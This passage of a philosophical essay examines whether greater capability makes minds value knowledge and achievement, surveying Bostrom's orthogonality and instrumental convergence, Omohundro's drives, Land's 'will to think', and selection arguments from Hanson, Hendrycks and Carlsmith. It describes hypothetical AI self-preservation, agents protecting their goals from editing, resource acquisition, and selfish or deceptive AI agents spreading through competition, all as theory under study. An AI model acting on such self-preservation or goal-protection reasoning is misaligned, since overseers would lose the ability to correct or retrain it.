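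De Courson and colleagues provide the main evidence against Mokyr. They compared 11 statistical models of how science developed in different countries. Adding the scientific output of a country's neighbours did not improve the predictions, whether or not the model already included the country's income. Poland and Hungary, for example, were close to Germany but did not develop lively scientific communities until their economies began to grow rapidly in the 19th century. The researchers conclude that exchanging ideas may have been important but that science also needed a certain level of wealth.

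Their measure of influence is crude, though. It assumes that a neighbour's influence falls with the square of the distance between capital cities, even though a letter from Paris has the same content in Warsaw as in Brussels. It also tracks scientific output, whereas Mokyr's claim is about a belief. Alternatively, the Industrial Revolution may have had no special cultural cause and may have started in England largely by accident.

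The belief in progress mostly gave people a reason to want useful knowledge. Someone can believe in progress and have no interest in a discovery that will never improve anything. Some people may have taken up science for its benefits and then come to love knowledge for its own sake, but the evidence doesn't show how often this happened.

Of all the causes so far, this one could most easily act on a machine, because it requires only that an agent take up values from others, not that it feel hunger or have a childhood. Language models learn from human writing, which includes several centuries of praise for science and invention. But a model that came to value science and invention this way would have done so because of its training text, not because it became more capable. The same text praises friendship, loyalty and God, so it gives the model no clear reason to stop valuing them.

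### Targets and measures

Institutions can change people's values by deciding what to count. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this "value capture". People start with values that are rich and hard to put into words. They then enter an institution that offers a simple version, usually a number, and gradually come to base their decisions on that instead. A student who came to university out of curiosity starts to choose courses by the grade they expect, and a scientist who wanted to find things out starts to think about citations.

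This is the most direct way achievement could crowd out other values. Numbers suit achievement much better than knowledge because they make success easy to see and compare. In both examples, the measure of achievement displaces curiosity, so knowledge and achievement compete, even though the hypothesis groups them together.

A later account, called "value collapse", explains why the damage can last. What people value affects what they notice. Once a school has defined a good education by its grades, teachers and students pay less attention to wisdom or civic duty, which the grades leave out, so they have fewer chances to notice that the definition is too narrow. This weakens what the philosopher William Wimsatt calls "error metabolism", the ability to find mistakes and use them to improve.

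Computers could make this worse by applying a fixed standard more thoroughly. Suppose a firm hires people using a list of criteria. A human recruiter may like an unusual application that doesn't meet them and realise that the list is missing something. Software that sorts applications by the list will reject such an application every time, so the firm won't learn what the list is missing.

The evidence for value capture consists mostly of examples like these, and it is hard to tell from behaviour whether anyone's values have changed. A student may chase grades only because employers ask for them. Taking the grades away would test this, because a student who wanted them only for a job would return to interesting courses, while one who felt lost without them would more likely be a case of value capture. Measurement also has benefits, since it would be hard to compare a student's work in mathematics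 and history, or the performance of two hospitals, without numbers. People can also resist value capture, as do the many runners who wear a step counter and still run for pleasure.

Capability affects values indirectly. A rich, well-organised society can measure more things than a poor one, so its members have more scores to try to improve. But what they come to value depends on what its institutions measure. A country that graded its citizens on time spent with their grandparents would push their values towards family.

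The mechanism can act on a machine if scores shape its behaviour, as they do when developers train an AI system by rewarding it for good results. The machine is in one respect more exposed than a student, because the score can directly change how it works. But a system that learned only from the score, unlike a student, never had a richer value to lose. Full value capture would require a system that first picked up broad values, for instance from human writing, and then lost them through training on a narrow target.

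### When machines do the thinking

Danaher's axiological futurism aims to map possible futures, not to predict which one will happen. Here, an axiology is a list of what is good and bad, together with a view of whose interests count and what matters most. It can change when people add or drop a good, count the interests of more or fewer beings, or change their priorities.

Danaher borrows Morris's idea that a society's values depend on its most basic resource, but replaces energy with intelligence, because getting energy takes intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems in different environments. In his model, every real society is a mixture of three pure types.

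| What the society relies on | Technologies that support it | Values it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Individual intelligence | Tools, drugs and implants that improve a person's abilities | Responsibility, self-determination, moral equality |
| Collective intelligence | Networks and communications | Solidarity, cohesion, common ownership |
| Artificial intelligence | AI and robots | Leisure, games, idleness, abundance |

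The last row is the opposite of what the crowding-out hypothesis predicts. If machines do all the important thinking, human intelligence loses its importance. People would enjoy what the machines provide and care less about knowing or achieving things themselves. So the most technologically capable of the three societies would value pleasure more than the other two.

Danaher's definition of values doesn't explain why a society that relied on AI would value leisure, though. It says that each type of society values whatever protects and encourages the kind of intelligence it relies on. Self-determination encourages individuals to solve their own problems, and solidarity helps groups work together, but idleness does nothing for artificial intelligence. By the same logic, a society that relied on AI should prize computing power, data and technical research, which is much closer to the hypothesis.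 Predicting leisure requires a different assumption, that people stop caring about a skill once they no longer need it.

That assumption is doubtful. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, and people still play chess. Danaher's own list for the AI society includes games, and playing a difficult game competently could easily be an achievement in Bradford's sense. People could go on valuing human knowledge and skill for their own sake even if machines made them useless as means. The prediction depends on how many people value them only as means, which nobody knows.

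In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) proposes that a possible future deserves attention only if it has positive support, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. Danaher's AI society meets this test, but so does its opposite, since there are precedents for both. Landed aristocrats lived for centuries on other people's work, and many of them spent their time hunting and gambling, while Robert Boyle used his inherited wealth to do chemistry. Hopster also objects to listing the possible goods in advance. Sustainability, for example, became a widely held value only in the last decades of the 20th century. A more capable society may add values that nobody has thought of yet, and neither Danaher's model nor the crowding-out hypothesis allows for many of those.

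Danaher calls the model overly simple and notes that it assumes a single technological cause. The model also assumes that human interests will still matter most, so its prediction is about people who live with AI, not the AI systems themselves. Those systems could pursue knowledge tirelessly even if the people they served turned to leisure.

### Which causes could act on a machine

| Cause | What it predicts for knowledge and achievement | Could it act on a machine? |
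|---|---|---|
| Scarcity and childhood (Inglehart) | More room for both once survival is secure, but no specific rise in either | Only if its wants can be satisfied and early training fixes its priorities |
| Source of energy (Morris) | Nothing direct | Perhaps, but with different pressures and so different values |
| Cities and schools (Greenfield) | More independence and novelty | Indirectly, through what city-dwellers and graduates write |
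| Affluence (Baumard) | More exploration, along with more trust and less materialism | Only if design or training gives it a similar response |
| Belief in progress (Mokyr) | More value on useful knowledge | Yes, if it learns values from people or other agents |
| Targets and measures (Nguyen) | More of whatever counts as achievement, often less curiosity | Yes, if scores shape its behaviour |
| Reliance on AI (Danaher) | Less of both among humans, and more leisure | No, because it concerns the people who rely on the machine |

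## The argument that a self-improving mind would come to value intelligence itself

Some writers think that a mind able to improve itself would come to value intelligence for its own sake as it thought harder about its own thinking, and that its other goals would fall away. Unlike the changes caused by hunger, schooling or official targets, this one would need no outside pressure. The British philosopher Nick Land has made the best-known case for this view. He rejects the orthogonality thesis and builds on instrumental convergence. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard form of both claims.

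### Intelligence without any particular goal

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If the thesis is right, a highly intelligent machine could spend its whole existence counting grains of sand on a beach or calculating digits of pi.

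Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build or how hard they would be to build. He also allows for exceptions. A very simple system can't hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom disputes the idea that a clever enough mind would discover what is truly worth wanting and then want it. David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. If he was right, a machine could learn that friendship is the highest good and still want only to count grains of sand. Bostrom argues that even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them. A mind could also be superb at planning but lack the ability to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man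 who plans sensibly for every day except future Tuesdays and doesn't care at all what he will suffer on them. We may call this man irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same means, because those means help with many final goals in many situations. The machine that counts sand has a reason to keep itself running even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it can't count once it is off.

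The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument a few years earlier. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he names four drives that such systems will have: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The basic AI drives* (2008) defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro expects a self-improving system to work out its exact goals, write them as a utility function and protect that function from change. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading, because most people fill in tax returns, whatever they want from life, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

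### Why almost any goal makes knowledge useful

In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that a system has reason to improve its algorithms or the speed at which it learns, because it will then perform better at everything it does from then on. This is true whatever its goal is and whether its designers built it from neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

The effect can be large. Suppose a machine has 100 days in which to make as many paperclips as possible. It starts at 1,000 a day, and each day of study adds 100 to its daily output. If it studies for *d* days first, it makes (100 − *d*) × (1,000 + 100*d*) paperclips. Studying for 45 days is best and yields 302,500 paperclips, compared with 100,000 without study. A machine with 1,000 days would study for 495 of them, and one with 10 days would not study at all.

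These machines all have the same goal, but the ones that last longer look much more curious. Until further study stops increasing the number of paperclips they can make, they behave like a machine that values knowledge for its own sake. The first machine reaches that point on day 46, when it starts making paperclips and never studies again, while a machine that valued knowledge for its own sake would keep studying even though it would make fewer paperclips.

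The same goes for efficiency. A paperclip maker saves electricity because it can use that electricity to make paperclips. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Omohundro, Self-Aware Systems, 2013) adds that every irrational habit is an opportunity for improvement, so systems with growing resources will become more and more rational. Agents would then reason more alike, but their final goals could differ as much as before. An observer would see knowledge and efficiency become dominant, much as the crowding-out hypothesis predicts, even though the agents' final values had not changed.

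Bostrom thinks that such agents would also try to keep their final goals, because an agent will do more to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. He lists some exceptions. An agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trust it, or change its goals because it already wants to become more compassionate. It might also drop part of its goals to save memory. For example, a machine that cared about both mathematics and the flavour of an extinct fruit could forget the fruit. It would lose a value, but the loss would be trivial because that value was very unlikely to affect its choices.

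### Land's argument

Land accepts Omohundro's list of drives but denies that they are only means. In a passage that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land writes that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". As evidence, he claims that every final value in nature began as a means and later came to be pursued for its own sake. Sex, for example, evolved because it produces children, but people who use contraception want sex without children.

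The rest of the argument runs through several short essays. Put in order, it has six steps:

1. An advanced mind can think about its own thinking, and therefore about its goals.
2. This kind of thinking changes the mind that does it, including its goals, in ways that the mind can't foresee until it has done the thinking.
3. A mind that avoids such thinking in order to protect a goal must trust something else above intelligence.
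4. It can't defend that choice, because any defence would be another piece of thinking.
5. So no goal is safe from further thinking except the goal of thinking itself, which Land calls the "will to think".
6. A self-improving mind will therefore end up valuing intelligence for its own sake, and will drop any goal that gets in the way.

Land also predicts that minds that hold back from improving themselves will lose to minds that don't. This prediction concerns selection among rivals, and it could be true even if reflection never changed a mind's goals.

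### Gandhi and the pill

Land develops steps 3 and 4 by changing a well-known thought experiment. In the original, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. The story illustrates why an agent would protect its goals.

Land thinks this case is too easy, because Gandhi knows in advance what the pill will do to his aims. In Land's version, the pill would greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence, but it might also change his aims, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't tell how, because only someone who had taken the pill could follow the reasoning that leads to the new aims. Land describes wanting the pill as having the will to think, and says that refusing it means trusting one's present values above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing.

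This is a better model of self-improvement than the original story, because a mind can't check conclusions it isn't yet clever enough to reach. But Gandhi can still reason about the risk. Suppose his only aim is to save lives, and he expects to save 1,000 without the pill. With it, he would save 10,000 if his aims stayed the same and cause 1,000 deaths if they changed. He should take the pill if the chance that his aims will stay the same is above 2 in 11, or about 18%. He would take it at 50%, even though he doesn't value intelligence for its own sake, and refuse it at 10%. So steps 3 and 4 are doubtful, because Gandhi can trust his own thinking completely and still conclude that he shouldn't risk changing his aims.

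Land could answer that Gandhi has no sound basis for a figure such as 18% or 50%. That may be so, but not knowing the odds is no reason to take the pill either. Gandhi also has options besides taking or refusing it, such as trying a smaller dose, watching what happens to other people who take it, or first working out which changes to his aims he would regard as corrections and which as damage.

The pill is more tempting if Gandhi suspects that his values are mistaken or confused. Perhaps he has never worked out whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and hopes that a smarter version of himself would know. Most humans are probably in this situation, and Land is right that it would be foolish to protect unexamined values no matter what. Even then, Gandhi would want the intelligence as a means of treating people rightly.

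### From means to ends

The argument depends mostly on step 5. A mind could keep changing its goals through reflection without ever coming to value intelligence most. Land thinks it would come to do so because getting whatever we want requires superior intelligence, so superior intelligence must be what we really want. But we can need something for every goal without wanting it for its own sake. Everyone who leaves a small island has to take the ferry, and most of them take it to get somewhere else.

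Land might reply that intelligence, unlike a ferry, also helps choose the destination. That is true, but a mind can use intelligence to choose its goals without making intelligence one of them. Land's conclusion requires a reason why a mind that reflects on its values would approve of intelligence and reject friendship. The fact that all reflection requires intelligence isn't enough, since human reflection also requires breathing and doesn't lead people to breathe as much as possible.

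The evidence from nature has a similar gap. Pollack grants that altruism, justice, loyalty and love may have begun as aids to reproduction. If so, the process that turns means into ends has left humans with many final values that exist side by side. A machine that had needed knowledge for long enough might come to love it in the same way, but that wouldn't give it a reason to stop loving anything else. If all of Omohundro's drives became final values in a mind, it would care about survival and resources as well as intelligence. It would also value protecting its existing goals, which is what Land says it must give up.

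Pollack starts from Land's view of nature but draws the opposite conclusion. If nature contains no built-in purposes, he writes, then he may choose any goal he likes, such as loving his neighbour. This is a fair reply to someone who tells humans to welcome the change, but we can't infer from it what a machine would do, since a machine might be unable to choose its goals so freely.

### Goals that shift with an agent's concepts

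Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, accepts Land's point that thinking changes goals but doubts that it leads all minds to the same one. She calls this position the obliqueness thesis, after the geometric term. If intelligence and goals were independent, one could draw them as two axes at right angles. If all minds came to share one goal as they became more intelligent, their goals would lie along a diagonal. Taylor thinks the truth is between these two cases.

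Taylor argues mainly against a strong form of orthogonality stated by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which holds that having an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than working out how to pursue that goal. Bostrom's claim about which minds are possible is weaker, and some of it might be true even if Taylor is right.

Her most persuasive argument is that people and machines express their goals in concepts, and learning replaces those concepts. Someone in 1750 might want to preserve every species and think of species as fixed kinds that God created. If they lived to read Darwin a century later, they would learn that species change and shade into one another. They could then try to protect populations, genes, whole habitats, or the process of evolution, which produces extinctions. Their old goal doesn't determine which of these to choose. Greater knowledge will therefore leave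 them with a somewhat different goal, but that goal need not involve any more love of knowledge than the old one.

Taylor also argues that intelligence makes preferences more consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. A clever agent would notice and change at least one of these preferences. So the most consistent sets of preferences will mostly belong to intelligent agents. This connection is real, but it affects only how the preferences fit together. An agent that always puts family before physics is as consistent as one that always does the reverse.

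Taylor uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, to illustrate how thinking could keep changing goals without making them all alike. A growing number of programs trade in a betting market, and a theorem prover settles the bets. If a statement has a proof, its probability approaches 100%. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and their probabilities can end up at many different values. But these probabilities still shift as the market makes them consistent with one another. Goals may behave the same way, though nobody has shown that they do.

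Another of her arguments suggests that a change in values would be hard to detect from behaviour. An agent's choices depend on how likely it thinks an outcome is and how much it values that outcome, but its behaviour reveals only the product of the two. Suppose one machine gives a research project a 10% chance of success and values success at 100, while another gives it a 20% chance and values success at 50. Both will pay up to 10 for the project. If a machine spends more on research after an upgrade, we therefore can't tell from its spending whether it values discovery more or merely expects more discoveries.

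Taylor expects different goals to produce much the same behaviour for a very long time. She thinks a superintelligence that cared about humans and one that cared only about paperclips would agree for millions of years that they should build computers, harvest the sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. They would disagree at the end about what to make with it all.

The obvious weakness in Taylor's account is that an agent might find a good way to translate its old goals into new concepts. Researchers have not found a general method that satisfies her, but few have worked on the problem. Humans often keep their values without such a method. People don't stop loving their children when they learn that children consist of atoms, and most new knowledge, such as a theorem in algebra, doesn't change a person's values.

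Obliqueness could still favour epistemic values if goals fade when their concepts become outdated. Taylor suggests that paperclips matter most to minds at roughly the human level and would seem an increasingly odd category to minds far above it. The difference between true and false beliefs, by contrast, should make sense to any mind that has beliefs. But a mind that deals with other minds will also keep the concepts of harm and agreement, so knowledge would not be the only value to last.

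Taylor guesses that values are only about 3 degrees away from the diagonal, which would make Land almost right, but she concedes that it is unclear what this number measures. Her arguments don't support such a small angle, because she gives reasons to expect values to move but hardly any reason to expect them to move towards intelligence.

### Narrow values that merge into broad ones

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a more specific way for values to change, in which an agent learns to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists do something similar with beliefs, as when Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. A scientist has to balance simplicity against fit with the data, whereas an agent systematising its values has to balance simplicity against keeping the values it already has, which Ngo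 calls conservatism.

His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with ordinary moral feelings and come to care mainly about total welfare, which covers many of those feelings and overrides the rest. Another example is a child who likes winning games and grows into an adult who wants to achieve something on a large scale. That would be real growth in an achievement value, and it doesn't require a change in wealth or schooling. But people rarely feel any need to unify some preferences, such as their tastes in food.

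Ngo also explains how merging could lead an agent to drop a value. If all but one of the agent's values merge into a simple one, the value left over will make up a large part of the remaining complexity, and the agent can become much simpler by dropping it.

Suppose an AI system values learning facts, solving hard problems, finding faster methods and keeping its promises to users. Each value takes 4 units of complexity to represent, and all four rely on a shared concept of what users want, which takes another 12. Suppose also that training drops a value only if this saves more than 10 units. Dropping promise-keeping would save only 4, because the other values still need the shared concept, so the system would keep it.

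Now the first three values merge into one, increasing understanding, which takes 6 units and doesn't refer to users. Promise-keeping is the only value that still needs the shared concept, so it now accounts for 16 of the 22 units. Dropping it would free all 16, and training removes it. This is crowding out in the strict sense, because the change in the system's epistemic values caused it to stop caring about promises.

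However, the result depends on the system needing the shared concept only for its values. Ngo points out that a value is simple or complex relative to the concepts an agent already uses to understand the world. A system that works with people has to predict what they want anyway, so it needs those 12 units whether or not it cares about promises. Dropping promise-keeping would again save only 4 units, and the system would keep the value.

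Epistemic values do not always become dominant either. If helpfulness, honesty and loyalty merged into benevolence, curiosity could be the value left out. In one of Ngo's examples, an AI system that likes curiosity, new tools and stockpiling resources comes to want power over the world. The system would then value knowledge only as a form of power, and would lose interest in facts that did not give it power.

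Ngo thinks that "maximizing intelligence" could be a fairly simple value even for a superintelligence, and that human flourishing might be almost as simple. He also expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less capacity and less data and so need simple values more. His account explains how knowledge could displace another value and why this might seldom happen.

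### Values that come with knowledge

Land, Taylor and Ngo discuss minds that start with goals of their own. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models are so different from such minds that neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence applies to them.

A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and which continuations are plausible depends on both the knowledge and the values of the people who wrote its training text. In Heylighen's example, a model given the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly complete it with a condemnation, because that is how people write. It does this without first listing the possible continuations and then checking them against a separate set of values. If someone asks a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will not suggest using human flesh,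 because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

Heylighen also argues that any intelligence that separated knowledge from values would fail. An answer of 500 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, could take 10^2000 different forms, and no computer could evaluate them all. This is a version of what philosophers call the frame problem. Animals and people avoid this problem because their many values, such as fear, hunger and affection, direct their attention to what matters. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have no such guide. If it set out to remove every obstacle to its plans, it would never finish. It might replace wooden parts with metal ones because of termites, then replace the metal with concrete because of rust, and then have to repair crumbling concrete.

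If Heylighen is right, having many competing values makes an agent flexible, so an agent that let knowledge displace its other values would become less intelligent. This is the opposite of the relationship that the crowding-out hypothesis proposes.

But the argument about language models doesn't refute Bostrom's version of orthogonality. Even if every existing model learned its values along with its knowledge, other kinds of mind would still be possible. Bostrom himself thinks a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Heylighen does give a good reason to doubt that values and intelligence will be independent in the systems people actually build, and those systems matter more for predictions.

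The frame problem is a weaker objection. Heylighen gives chess as an example of a game with far too many possible sequences of moves to search, yet computer programs whose only goal is to win beat every human player. The programs use rules of thumb to recognise promising positions. Heylighen replies that such rules work only for particular kinds of problem, but an agent could learn different rules for different problems, as people do. A feeling that a position looks promising guides attention without being a final value. Convergence also doesn't require an agent to remove every obstacle. A paperclip maker that protected itself from the ten most likely obstacles would already behave as Bostrom predicts.

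### Whether an agent would keep its goals

Bostrom's argument about protecting goals applies to any agent that can edit its own goals, whether they came from human writing, as a language model's may have, or from somewhere else. An agent that had learned to care about science, friendship and fairness would judge a proposed edit by all three. It would have a reason to refuse an edit that made it stop caring about friendship, because it would then do less for its friends. On this view, an agent's ability to improve itself protects its other values from being crowded out.

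Rhys Southan and two fellow philosophers dispute this reasoning in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all of the first day but doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but by then she no longer wants it blue. There seems to be no moment when she wanted a blue wall and failed to do what it required.

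A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that there is such a moment. When Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she presses it. Southan answers that not finishing the painting job is a failure only for someone who still has the goal.

The disagreement depends on which goal an agent uses to judge the future. Suppose a machine can either make 10 paperclips a day for 100 days, or make 10 today and then switch to wanting cakes. If it judges both plans by its present goal, it will keep that goal, because the first plan yields 1,000 paperclips and the second yields 10. If it judges each day by whatever goal it will have on that day, it loses nothing by switching. It might even do best to adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy, such as wanting nothing to happen.

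People usually judge the future in the first way. Parents who learned that a drug would make them indifferent to their children would not be reassured to hear that they wouldn't mind afterwards. Southan accepts that an AI system might be built to care in this way too, and claims only that rationality alone doesn't require it. This counts against Bostrom's claim that nearly any intelligent agent would protect its goals, but it doesn't support Land. An agent that didn't mind losing its goals could drift towards idleness or cakes as easily as towards knowledge.

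Even an agent that wants to keep its goals can protect them only from changes it notices. Editing a utility function is deliberate, but concepts can shift or values can merge gradually during learning, which is called value drift. Training may also change a system's values long before the system understands them well enough to defend them.

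## The argument from competition between agents

The values that dominate a population can change even if no agent's values ever do. Suppose some agents put all their resources into growing and becoming more competent, while others use some of theirs for art, friends or worship. The first kind will grow faster and eventually own nearly everything. Unlike Land's argument about self-improving minds, this one relies only on selection.

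### A small cost over a long time

Suppose two lineages, which could be families, firms or groups of AI systems that copy themselves, start with equal resources. The first reinvests everything and grows by 2% per period. The second spends a tenth of its growth on other things it values, so it grows by 1.8%. After 100 periods, the second still holds 45% of the total. After 1,000 it holds about 12%, and after 3,000 less than 0.3%.

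The second lineage still grows richer. After 1,000 periods it has 56 million times its starting resources and devotes 56 million times as much to art and friends, which it gives the same weight as before. Only the population average has changed, because the share of all resources that goes to art and friends in each period has fallen by three quarters. In Rescher's terms this is redistribution. It does the second lineage little harm unless the first uses its size to take the second's resources.

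### From space colonists to AI companies

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to space colonists who settle at "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. He assumes that colonists' values vary, that each colony can act on its own values, that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, and that the process has gone on for a very long time.

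Under these conditions, the frontier selects for speed. If colonists at the frontier could keep up and still multiply, some of them could multiply a little less and travel a little faster. They would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This would continue until colonists at the frontier had no growth left to trade for speed. At that point, on average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis would survive to settle another.

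The result depends on selection acting over many generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's colonists, who travel short distances and so go through many generations, with colonists who travel very long distances and go through few, so selection would have less time to change them.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) is about competition mostly between human minds running on computers. In one scenario, these minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software until nobody conscious is left. In another, minds that do nothing but work displace those that keep some time for fun. Bostrom lists things that people enjoy for their own sake and that might disappear, including philosophy and scientific discovery as well as love, humour and sport.

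In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) extends the argument to AI companies. Natural selection requires variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, because companies will build many versions, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Suppose one company tells its AI agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

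The traits he expects to spread include deception and the pursuit of power, neither of which is a love of knowledge. Which traits spread would also depend on what customers and courts can detect, since an agent caught breaking the law is bad for business.

### Growing now and spending later

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that selection favours growth as a final value. An agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to grow first, which is known as instrumental convergence. In the example, the second lineage could postpone its spending on art and friends, grow at 2% like its rival, and keep its half of the total.

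The patient lineage would also have more to spend on art and friends. After 1,000 periods, it has about 400 million times its starting resources, all of them available to spend. If a lineage spends a tenth of its growth along the way, the total of what it has spent and what it still holds is only about 62 million times its starting resources. Selection therefore favours patient agents, whether they care about art, happiness or paperclips.

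If this is right, why did evolution produce animals that want food and sex instead of animals that patiently plan for their descendants? Christiano answers that animals can't plan that far ahead, so they need immediate appetites that lead them to survive and multiply. Humans plan better, but they can't reliably pass on their values to their children. Foundations have a similar problem, because they hire staff from the same population as everyone else and slowly take on its values. Machines that plan far ahead and copy themselves exactly would not have these limitations.

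However, some values can't be acted on later. Christiano accepts that people who mainly care about what happens to themselves in the near future will lose influence to people who care about the distant future. Love for particular people has the same disadvantage, since a parent can't wait 1,000 periods to care for a sick child. Most knowledge can be sought later, because a theorem will still be there to prove. Selection for patience could therefore favour epistemic values over personal attachments. But it would favour any other goal that can be postponed just as much, such as creating as many happy strangers as possible.

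Another difficulty is knowing when to stop waiting. As long as a rival is still growing, using resources for anything but growth means falling behind, and a lineage that postpones its other values forever behaves the same as one that has none. Space colonists would at least have a natural stopping point, because the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies they can reach. Once they have settled the last of these, they can't gain anything more by racing.

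### The cost of keeping a narrow goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that patience isn't enough. Its author accepts Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis, but thinks that agents whose goals involve expanding their intelligence, options and understanding of the world will have an advantage over agents with narrow goals, because keeping a narrow goal takes a lot of resources.

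A machine that wants paperclips and comes to understand physics far better than we do has to keep working out which arrangements of matter count as paperclips in its new terms. It also has to keep caring about paperclips after learning that it wants them only because of an accident in its training, and to reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. It may be competing with machines that want intelligence itself and face none of these difficulties.

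The outcome depends heavily on how much keeping the goal slows a lineage's growth. If it slows growth by a ten-thousandth, from 2% to 1.9998% per period, the lineage will still hold 49.95% of the total after 1,000 periods. Its share would take about a million periods to fall to 12%. Growth can't last that long, since even 10,000 periods at 2% would multiply a lineage's resources by 10^86, and the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. A difference this small would matter only if the lineages kept fighting over the same resources after growth had ended.

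Wanting intelligence has a similar drawback. A machine that wants more intelligence must keep deciding what counts as intelligence as its concepts change, which is probably harder than deciding what counts as a paperclip. Taylor's argument that learning shifts goals applies both to this machine and to one that wants paperclips.

The author cites human science as weak evidence. Evolution gave our ancestors a drive to explore the next valley and a desire for status, and some of their descendants now map the radiation left over from the Big Bang or ruin their lives over chess. These drives broadened when combined with general intelligence. But the author also notes that people now care about animal welfare, dead strangers and fictional characters, which suggests that intelligence broadens many values at once rather than causing knowledge to displace the others. The author also admits that people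 still care about food and sex.

The author names several findings that would count against the argument:

- increasingly capable models keep their exact training targets even when their concepts change a great deal;
- systems that can modify themselves protect whatever goals they started with;
- agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments;
- reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or machines.

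The author also concedes that one agent might fix a narrow goal in place before selection has time to act. The author expects successful agents to increasingly pursue their goals by becoming more intelligent. Instrumental convergence predicts this too, so observing it wouldn't show that agents had come to value intelligence for its own sake. The third finding on the list is the most useful test of the claim about selection, because the others mostly concern how individual minds change.

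### Ants and the price of thinking

A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* objects that ants are very successful without being very intelligent, because they are well adapted to their surroundings. Simple software agents could do even better, since they could reproduce using few resources and copy useful tricks from their competitors. Huge numbers of them might outcompete a few very intelligent agents. The author replies that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that if they were, humans could change the environment faster than ants could adapt. This is a good reply about ants, but it doesn't address software that adapts much faster than they do.

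Another commenter points out that thinking uses energy, so selection should remove any intelligence that isn't useful enough to justify the energy it uses. Once agents have found all the available sources of energy, the most competitive agent may not be the most intelligent. Others answer that intelligence also helps agents get energy, and that the species that thinks the most has taken control of most of the energy on Earth. Both sides could be right about different periods. Intelligence is a large advantage while there is a lot left to discover, and the human record comes from such a period.

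Some critics also object that people mostly keep their values when they learn new concepts, as students do after a course in quantum mechanics. This objection applies to Taylor too. The author replies that such a course doesn't make anyone vastly more intelligent. That is true, but it gives up part of the argument, which was that a narrow goal is a disadvantage because concepts change. Another commenter gives a better reply, that some new beliefs matter much more than others, as when losing faith in God changes a person's aims more than learning physics would.

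### When good values can't copy the winner's strategy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how far patience can protect other values in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). Christiano's reply relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, a term Carlsmith takes from him. The assumption is roughly that agents with good values can use the same strategies as their rivals and differ only in what they finally do with their resources.

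Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off. Two civilisations might burn whole galaxies for fuel in a race against each other, even though one would rather use the galaxies for happy people and the other for paperclips. Both would gain from an agreement to slow down.

The second problem arises when a rival has no such interest. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust will burn a galaxy if that makes it even 1% faster on its way to the next one. An agent that wants to use the galaxy for something else must either burn it too or fall behind. It can't bargain with the locust, because the locust wants to burn galaxies. Even so, a patient agent could burn some galaxies early on, when each brings many more within reach, and stop when there are few left to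 win. Carlsmith thinks the severity of the problem depends on unsettled questions about space travel and war.

Good agents can face other disadvantages even when none of their rivals are locusts. An agent that refuses to lie rules out some strategies permanently, as in Hendrycks's example of the law-abiding AI, and can't make up for this by being patient. Good agents may also have to protect frail humans, whom their rivals can ignore. Some agents may not care whether their values drift, so they don't have to spend resources preventing it.

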